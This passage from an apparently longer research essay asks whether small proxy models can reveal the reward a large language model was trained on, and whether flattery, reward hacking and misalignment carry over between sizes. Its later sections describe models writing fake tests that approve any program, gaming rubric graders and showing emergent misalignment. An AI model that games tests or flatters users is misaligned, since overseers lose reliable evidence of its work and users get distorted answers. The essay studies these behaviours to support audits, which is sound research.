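Getting the details of the learning wrong did much less harm. Giles and Chan also tested a family of learners whose parameter λ controls how much a learner relies on the rewards it received rather than on its own estimates of future reward. When the true λ was 0.5, observers who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent. Only the most extreme mismatches were about as bad as ignoring the learning.

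This is mildly encouraging for simulation, because an investigator usually knows that the target was trained by reinforcement learning and may be unsure only about the settings. But 20 per cent is still a low probability for the right answer. The observers also knew the temperature and had the true reward on their list, which a real investigator can't count on.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn how an agent plans instead of assuming it. They simulated six kinds of agent on 14-by-14 grids. One was optimal, one was short-sighted, two were tempted by nearby rewards in different ways, and two misjudged the risk of slipping. They also simulated a noisy version of each, making twelve in total. They trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used it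 to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. They compared it with networks trained to imitate an optimal or a noisily optimal agent, and with an exact planning algorithm that assumed near-optimal behaviour.

The score was the true reward that an agent would earn by optimally pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The averages below come from the reported results for individual agents.

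| Planner used to infer the reward | Six agents without noise | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm, assumes near-optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |
| Network, assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes noisy optimality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact algorithm with an approximate network. This was true for the six agents without noise. The exact algorithm worked very well on them and beat the learned network on all six, although its assumption was slightly wrong for five. On the noisy agents, where the assumption was more seriously wrong, the exact algorithm did far worse on average and scored below 10 per cent for two of them.

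For a language model, a real training run with slightly wrong settings is analogous to the exact algorithm, and a statistical model of training that takes little compute is analogous to the network. Developers have many models whose rewards they know, so they could use those models to learn how their training turns rewards into behaviour, or at least to check that their simulations turn rewards into behaviour in the same way.

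Learning the planning process and the reward together does not work when nothing constrains either. When Shah and colleagues tried it with no known rewards and without first training the network to imitate an optimal agent, the scores were close to zero. They cite an earlier proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that explains why. For any reward, some planning process produces the observed behaviour, even if it is only one that ignores the reward and always does the same thing. An investigator who keeps adjusting the simulated training until a favoured candidate fits takes the same risk. The settings should come from the developer's records or from trials on known rewards. If the investigator has to search for them, the search should cover the same range for every candidate.

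### The influence of the starting model

The choice of starting model may matter more than most settings. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* compares eight training set-ups that combine two instruction-tuned starting models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two sets of feedback (UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF) and two methods (DPO and PPO). UltraFeedback emphasised truthfulness and following instructions, while HH-RLHF put more emphasis on harmlessness.

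The researchers tested checkpoints on questions about tact. In one, somebody who has baked a cake asks a speaker how it tasted. The question gives the speaker's honest rating, from one to five stars, and the language model chooses among eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a cognitive science model to these choices. It treats each choice as a compromise between giving information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to be a certain kind of speaker, and the fit gives a weight for each aim.

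Qwen put more weight on information than Llama, whichever feedback and method the researchers used. Both models put more weight on it when trained on UltraFeedback than on HH-RLHF, but training on the same feedback did not make them converge. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training.

The paper says only that the starting model "may have an outsized impact", and this caution is justified. Each model trained for a single pass through the feedback, and longer training might have made them more alike. DPO and PPO may have produced similar results partly because PPO's reward model was trained on parts of the same two datasets. All the set-ups began with supervised training on the preferred responses, which could have reduced the differences between the starting models. The weights describe choices among eight fixed remarks and depend on a theory of human politeness that may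 not suit language models. Still, the result agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that most of the variation in refusals came from pretraining.

If the investigator cannot get the real starting model and uses another, comparing the proxies' final behaviour with the target's could be misleading. It may be better to compare how much each model changed. Suppose the target's reference model flattered in 20 per cent of its responses and the target flatters in 50 per cent. The odds of flattery have risen fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. With the same fourfold rise, a proxy that starts at 5 per cent would reach only about 17 per cent. In the ideal case, the same reward at the same β would produce both results, even though the final shares look like a clear mismatch. This method assumes that training came close to the best policy, so it is a fallback for when the right checkpoint isn't available.

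### Following the training between checkpoints

Checkpoints saved during the target's training can help even when the investigator knows little about the finished run. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, infer an agent's reward from the changes between its successive versions. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that each update moves the agent's parameters in the direction that increases the reward fastest.

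Imagine a model with only two parameters. A reward for agreement would move them by 3 and 1, and a reward for praise by 1 and 2. If the parameters actually moved by 7 and 4, training must have given agreement a weight of 2 and praise a weight of 1, because 2 × (3, 1) + 1 × (1, 2) = (7, 4). With many parameters and noisy estimates, no weights will fit exactly, so the method chooses the weights w that minimise

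Σ ‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t − α_t · G_t · w‖²

Here θ_t is the agent's parameters at step t, α_t is the learning rate, and each column of G_t is the direction in which one feature would push the parameters. The sum is over all observed steps. The method does not require the agent to have reached its best policy, where the push would be zero and the updates would provide no information.

In a gridworld with five kinds of terrain, Ramponi and colleagues could recover the weights from one update when they had plenty of data to estimate the directions. With little data, using several updates made up for the noise. The method also recovered the weights when the agents learned by Q-learning and other algorithms that do not follow the assumed rule. In tests on two simulated robots trained with PPO, the method was not given the true parameters or learning rates, so it estimated them from the robots' movements.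 New agents trained on the inferred rewards from the same starting policy did well on the true reward for both robots, although one learned more slowly than the original.

This method would be harder to apply to language models. Developers seldom save a checkpoint after every update, and the direction in which training moves the parameters changes over hundreds of steps. Their optimisers rescale each parameter's update, so the parameters do not move exactly in the assumed direction. The features also have to include whatever the reward depended on.

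An investigator can instead restart the simulation at each checkpoint. The investigator trains proxies from the first checkpoint on each candidate reward, for the same number of steps the target took to reach the second checkpoint, and then compares them with that checkpoint. New proxies then start from the second checkpoint. Small errors in the simulated training have less time to build up, and the proxies start with any useful behaviors that the target learned by chance earlier, such as tactful corrections. This takes no more training steps than simulating the whole run once for each candidate.

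In one test, Giles and Chan gave an agent four possible rewards that differed only by potential shaping, so an experienced agent would behave identically under all of them and the observer learned nothing from watching it. When the agent was still learning, the observer in one setting became almost certain of the true reward within 500 journeys, because the four rewards changed the agent's behaviour differently as it learned. Checkpoints could similarly separate candidates that lead to the same finished model. If most of a language model's change happens in the first quarter of training, an auditor who can get only a few checkpoints should ask for early ones.

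## Whether results from small models carry over to large ones

Even with the right reward, prompts and settings, a proxy with 8 billion parameters may behave differently from a target with hundreds of billions. A small simulation is useful only if some part of its result also holds at the larger size. The level of a behaviour might carry over, so that a reward for agreement makes small and large models flatter users equally often. The ranking of rewards might carry over instead, so that the reward producing the most flattery in small models also produces the most in large ones. Or the trend with size might continue, so that investigators can predict what a larger model will do after training models of several sizes.

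### Why a correct ranking is not enough

The test compares the proxies' statistics directly with the target's, so it assumes that the level of a behaviour such as flattery carries over from small models to large ones. It isn't enough for small models to rank the rewards correctly by how much flattery they produce, because the investigator is looking for the reward that comes closest to the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target flatters in 62 per cent of its responses and that every reward produces about 20 points less flattery in small proxies than in models of the target's size. The correct reward's proxies would then flatter in only about 42 per cent of responses, and the test could favour a wrong reward whose proxies came closer to 62.

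| Candidate reward | Flattery at the target's size | Flattery in small proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 80% | 61% |
| Agreement | 60% | 40% |
| Warmth | 45% | 25% |

The rewards' scores fall in the same order at both sizes, but the reward that best matches the target changes. The investigator picks praise because the small praise proxies come within 1 point of the target, while the agreement proxies miss it by 22. At full size, agreement would have missed by only 2 points and praise by 18, so the investigator would have picked agreement.

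The test requires the candidates' discrepancies to rank in the same order in small models as in large ones. They will if levels carry over, or if the investigator knows how levels change with model size well enough to correct for it.

Small errors in the proxies' discrepancies don't change which candidate wins when one is far ahead. *σTransfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo et al., 2026) proves a bound for a different problem, in which a small network is used to make choices for a large one, and the same argument works here. If the difference in size changes each candidate's discrepancy by at most ε, the proxies' winner is at most 2ε further from the target at full size than the best candidate. A lead of more than 2ε among the proxies guarantees the same winner at full size. In the table, ε is 20 points, so praise would need a lead of more than 40 points for that guarantee, and its lead is 21. Measuring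 ε for real models requires training large ones on known rewards.

### When the small model cannot do what the reward favours

The worst errors happen when a reward favours a strategy that the small model cannot carry out. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a traffic simulation in which an agent drove a car that had to merge onto a busy motorway. Its reward was the average speed of all the cars, although the designers wanted short journeys. Small networks learned to merge. Larger ones learned to stop before merging, because this kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving fast. An investigator who trained a small network on the same reward to explain the stationary car would get a car that merges, and would wrongly reject that reward as the explanation. Pan and colleagues also found that behaviour could change suddenly once agents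 passed some threshold of capability.

With a language model, the strategy might be to write a fake test that approves any program. Suppose that the large reference model does this once in 1,000 responses and the small one once in 10 million. In a run of 256,000 responses, the large model would sample the strategy about 256 times and could learn from it, but only about 2.5 per cent of the small model's runs would sample it at all. Running more seeds would hardly help, because nearly all the small proxies would still never sample it.

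*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold of this kind in a coding environment. Visible cheating appeared only in models that showed, when probed directly, some ability to predict what the evaluator would accept. That ability depended on instruction tuning as well as size. In all three families tested at 7 to 8 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned model scored higher than the base model (0.82 compared with 0.65 for Llama 3). An investigator could therefore probe a proxy model for this ability before training it, and should choose one that has been through the same earlier training stages as the target.

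Using harder tasks can have a similar effect to using a smaller model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that every model cheated less often on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval ones, and attributed this to cheats being harder to carry out. A proxy might cheat on simple tasks, as the target does, but look honest on difficult ones.

One way to detect the problem is to score the target's responses with the candidate reward. If they score far above anything the proxies write, the proxies have missed responses that the reward favors, so their failure to match the target is weak evidence against that reward. The high scores do not confirm the reward either, since a capable model may score well on many rewards it never trained on.

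The investigator can also fine-tune the proxy on examples of the strategy first, and then train it on each candidate reward. This tests whether the reward makes the model keep using the strategy, rather than whether it leads the model to discover it. A reward for honest, working code should make fake tests rarer, while a reward for passing the tests should make them more common. This only helps if the proxy can learn the strategy.

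### What has carried over

Developers face a related problem when they use small models to plan the training of large ones. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, asked how to divide a fixed number of training examples between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They tried five splits, from all supervised to all reinforcement, on Llama and Qwen models, and tested the models on maths, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness.

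The best split for a small model was not always the best for a larger one. The near-optimal region, meaning all the splits that scored within a set percentage of the best, carried over more reliably. In tests with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the split in the middle of the smallest model's region, when used for a larger model, came within 5 per cent of the larger model's best score in 94.3 per cent of cases and within 10 per cent in 97.1 per cent.

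These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the target was easy to hit. With the 10 per cent tolerance, 55 to 75 per cent of the possible splits counted as successes for most tasks on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, so a split chosen at random would have succeeded more often than not. The result still suggests using proxies to shortlist candidate rewards, then training larger models on the few that remain. Wang, Verma and colleagues also trained and tested on the same kinds of task, and they warn that performance on other tasks scales less predictably. A flattery audit depends on predicting behaviour on other tasks, since a reward for warmth in customer service may affect answers about history.

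A more direct kind of transfer takes what a small model learned and applies it to a large one. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and used the results to train one with 8 billion. The usual method, on-policy distillation, has the large model write text and adjusts its probabilities towards the small trained model's. The large model then picks up the small one's general weaknesses along with what it learned from the reward. Fu and colleagues passed on only the change that reinforcement learning had caused. For each possible next token a, they computed

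Δ(a) = log π_small(a) − log π_small,ref(a)

and trained the large model towards

π_large(a) ∝ π_large,ref(a) · e^(Δ(a)/λ)

This has the same form as the formula for the best policy, with the small model's log ratio in place of the reward. A larger λ keeps the large model closer to its starting point. The table gives average scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the training signal | Maths | Coding | Instruction following |
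|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.3 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| 1.7B model, distillation | 28.3 | 35.8 | 47.7 |
| 1.7B model, change only | 36.6 | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| 4B model, distillation | 43.6 | 31.9 | 54.3 |
| 4B model, change only | 47.5 | 35.3 | 56.3 |

Passing on only the change worked better in every case except instruction following with the smaller model. The smaller model's changes also needed more damping (λ = 1.5 instead of 1). For comparison, training the 8-billion-parameter model directly with 400 steps of reinforcement learning gave a maths score of 44.5.

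The small and large models may have learned different things even when scores are good. Fu and colleagues compared the 1.7-billion-parameter model's changes with those in the larger model trained directly on maths. Across the tokens of 2,048 responses, the median correlation was 0.64, but the median rank correlation was 0.32. Ordinary correlation gives more weight to extreme values, so the largest changes probably matched well between the two models, and the order of the rest much less.

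To use this method in an audit, an investigator could train a small proxy on each candidate reward, apply the resulting changes in its token probabilities to the target's own reference model, sample responses, and compare them with the target's. This would remove many of the differences that existed between the small and large models before reinforcement learning. The method requires access to the reference model's probabilities and a vocabulary shared by both models, and it cannot reproduce a strategy that the small proxy never learned.

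Deng and colleagues' simulator of cheating works on a similar principle. They fitted it to a model with 0.6 billion parameters and tested it on one with 4 billion. For each training prompt, the simulator starts from the larger model's log-odds of cheating, estimated from responses written before training, and adds the shifts learned from the smaller model. The starting rate alone was a poor guide, because a model that cheated more often before training could take longer to reach the point where half its responses were cheats.

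This is the best evidence here that something about misbehaviour carries over between model sizes, because the training was reinforcement learning and the measurement was of cheating instead of skill. But the larger model was only about seven times the size of the smaller one, and both could carry out the cheat. By comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, is about 84 times the size of an 8-billion-parameter proxy.

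### Settings that change the answer

Small runs can also mislead because their results depend on the training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, studied the common practice of choosing pretraining data by training small models on each option with identical settings. At one learning rate, a model with 125 million parameters did better when trained on one data set than on a more thoroughly deduplicated version of it, but the result reversed when they raised the rate slightly.

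An approximation for a single training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the change in the test loss is roughly

−aη + bη²

where a measures how well the step's direction suits the test, and b reflects the curvature of the loss. Suppose that one data set has a = 10 and b = 40, and another has a = 8 and b = 10. At η = 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.096 and the second by 0.079. At η = 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.6 and the second by 0.7, so the order has reversed.

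At very low learning rates, only the first term matters. When Wang, Wu and colleagues trained the small models this way, the resulting ranking of 23 data sets correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models. At a standard learning rate, the two rankings differed greatly.

This remedy suits an audit less well, because developers choosing data want to know which option will be best once they have tuned everything for it, whereas an investigator wants to know what one particular training run did with the settings it used. A very low learning rate would mostly show the first changes that each candidate reward makes to the reference model. It would miss habits that reinforcement learning strengthens only after those changes have begun, such as a tactful correction that first appears halfway through a run.

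The ranking of training methods can change with model size. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems using methods that included SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference model.

| Method | Accuracy at 1.5B | Accuracy at 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
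| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Li attributes the reversal to size. Only the 7-billion-parameter models used low-rank adapters, but adapters made no detectable difference to a 3-billion-parameter model. The evidence at 7 billion is weaker than it appears, because a software fault made runs with different seeds identical, and after fixing it Li reran only the two middle sizes, 1.5 and 3 billion. Part of the reversal comes from the format of the answers. At the largest size, SimPO's answers followed the required format especially well, while the supervised model lost 3.9 points for correct answers in the wrong format. A flattery measure that looks for particular phrases could reverse a ranking in the same way if small and large models flatter in different words.

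Below a certain size, reinforcement learning may hardly work at all. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, used PPO to train five models with 70 to 410 million parameters on three collections of text. They found three ways in which training could fail:

- Some standard software silently froze the adapter, so the run appeared normal but changed nothing.
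- Low-precision arithmetic made the probability ratios that PPO relies on exceed a million in the smallest models.
- Errors in the reward model drove the policy to write incoherent text.

The frozen adapter is especially dangerous for an audit because the proxy would keep all of the reference model's habits, and an investigator might conclude that the candidate reward has no effect on behaviour.

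Even after the researchers fixed all three problems, reward rose significantly in only 3 of the 15 combinations of model and text, and fell significantly in one. Every gain above 0.2 came from a model that already wrote fluently, with a perplexity below 20. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. Fluency was not enough, because three combinations with a perplexity below 20, all on news articles, gained nothing.

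The smallest model, Pythia-70M, did not improve on any of the texts. Yet Joselowitz and colleagues nearly halved the toxicity of a model that size, presumably because avoiding toxic words takes less skill than writing coherent prose. The size a proxy needs to be therefore depends on the reward, so an investigator needs to check that the proxy is large enough for each candidate reward.

### Cheating and misalignment at different sizes

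Apart from the work on cheating, these studies measured how well models performed tasks, which may be weak evidence of their objectives. For example, a model can get better at maths while flattering users more, less or as often as before.

An early study of how reward and behaviour come apart found smooth trends. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As a policy learned to score higher on one of the imitations, its score from the large model first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they described the large model's score by the curve

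score = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted numbers. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and beyond that point further training on the imitation makes the responses worse. The fitted numbers changed smoothly with the size of the imitation, so the results at several sizes could predict those at another. Pan and colleagues' sudden shifts show that such predictions will not always work.

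In recent studies, how reward hacking changes with model size depends on the setting. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not really meet rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes, although a separate panel of graders judged the larger models' answers to be better. A small proxy would have predicted the rise in exploitation well, but it would have been a poor guide to the quality of the larger models' answers.

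The effect of model size can also depend on the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on an outcome-only reward still had a "worse rate" of 54.9 per cent. With a reward that took the answer into account, the rate was 26.4 per cent and improved further with model size. An investigator therefore cannot measure the effect of size under one candidate reward and apply the same correction to the others.

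*SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents of different abilities, measuring cheating as the gap between their scores on visible tests and on hidden ones. Stronger agents cheated less by this measure. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but the weaker ones failed more of the hidden ones. The comparison used existing models with different training, so it does not isolate the effect of size. A weak model may also fail hidden tests because it cannot build a complete program, without having exploited anything, so the same gap can mean different things for a small proxy and a larger target.

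*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that larger models were more likely to flatter users by repeating back their preferred answers. That evidence is old for this field, and newer models have been trained very differently. But if large reference models still start out more inclined to agree, that is another reason to compare changes in flattery instead of final levels.

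Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code gives harmful answers to unrelated questions, is the hardest case for small proxies. The two models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found it with both seeds had 235 and 671 billion parameters. The seven models that never showed a significant effect had between 4 and 120 billion. Across all the models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion, the correlation between size and severity was 0.67. It was 0.90 when they trained models on bad medical advice instead.

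An investigator using proxies of up to 120 billion parameters would have seen at most an unreliable effect in a few models, and would probably have predicted little effect at 235 billion. But size does not explain everything. The base version of the 671-billion-parameter model showed the effect with only one seed, and models that were better aligned beforehand tended to deteriorate more. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which found that larger ones were, if anything, less misaligned, though the result was not statistically significant. These findings all concern supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may have different thresholds.

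### Predicting a larger model before training it

The effect of model size depends on the reward and the behaviour, so an investigator has to measure it. They can train models of several sizes on rewards they have chosen, fit a trend for each reward, and use it to predict how a larger model will behave. They record the prediction before training the larger model, then check how far off the prediction was.

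Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward for agreement raises the log-odds of flattery by 0.8 in a model with 1 billion parameters, by 1.1 in one with 4 billion and by 1.4 in one with 16 billion. Each fourfold increase in size adds 0.3, so the predicted rise at 64 billion is 1.7. If the 64-billion-parameter reference model flatters in 20 per cent of its responses, the trained one should flatter in about 58 per cent. Using the smallest model's rise of 0.8 unchanged would predict 36 per cent, and a target model that flattered in 58 per cent of its responses would then look like evidence against the reward it was actually trained on.

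The prediction needs a margin of error. If the log-odds vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the investigator trains S models at each of the three sizes, the variance of the difference between the prediction and a single larger run is

σ² · (1 + 7/(3S))

With σ = 0.3 and five models per size, the standard deviation of that difference is 0.36, so the larger model's flattery should fall between 49 and 66 per cent about two thirds of the time. Two rewards whose predictions differ by only 5 percentage points would be very hard to tell apart. This range accounts only for chance and assumes that the straight line continues. If the real error is much larger, either the line is wrong or the behaviour has crossed a threshold.

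Checking the prediction with one run at 64 billion parameters takes a lot of computation, but less than the 15 smaller runs combined. If every model writes the same number of tokens, the large run takes as much computation as 64 runs of the smallest model, while the 15 smaller runs together take as much as 105. The investigator could check a few rewards at the largest size and use the prediction errors to widen the margins for the others. Ideally, at least one of the rewards checked would favour a difficult strategy, since a trend that holds for easy habits such as agreement may not hold for fake tests.

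Training settings should also stay comparable across model sizes. Bergna and colleagues describe a method that rescales the learning rate and other quantities for each layer as a network gets wider. Researchers used it to choose settings on a model with 40 million parameters, then pretrained a model with 6.7 billion parameters using those settings. This result does not establish whether the same rescaling keeps reinforcement learning comparable across sizes.

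A better choice of statistic can make trends easier to see. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, tracked models as they trained on more text. The larger models steadily improved on a set of difficult maths problems, but the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy was noisy and drifted downwards. The researchers then measured the probability that the small model gave to a stronger model's written reasoning, giving more weight to tokens the stronger model was confident about. This weighted probability rose smoothly, and a curve fitted to it predicted the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks with an average error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

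An audit could similarly measure the probability that each proxy gives to a fixed set of flattering and tactful responses. If training raises the probability of a tactful correction from one in 10 million to one in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 responses will probably contain none either before or after training, but the log-probability will have risen by 4.6. Small proxies could then show whether a reward makes a behaviour more or less likely, even while the behaviour is still too rare to observe.

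Koh and colleagues also fitted a curve on one pretraining data set and used it, unchanged, to predict how a 7-billion-parameter model would perform after training on another. Investigators would need to do the same kind of check with rewards, fitting the effect of model size for some rewards and predicting it for one they had left out. If the prediction was accurate, they could correct the proxies for a new candidate reward without training a large model on it.

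The investigator still has to extrapolate from the largest model they can train to the target. Successful predictions at 64 billion parameters make it more likely that the trend continues to 600 billion, but emergent misalignment became consistent only above 200 billion, which is larger than most investigators can train. A developer could check the extrapolation by training one full-size model on a known reward and comparing the result with the prediction.
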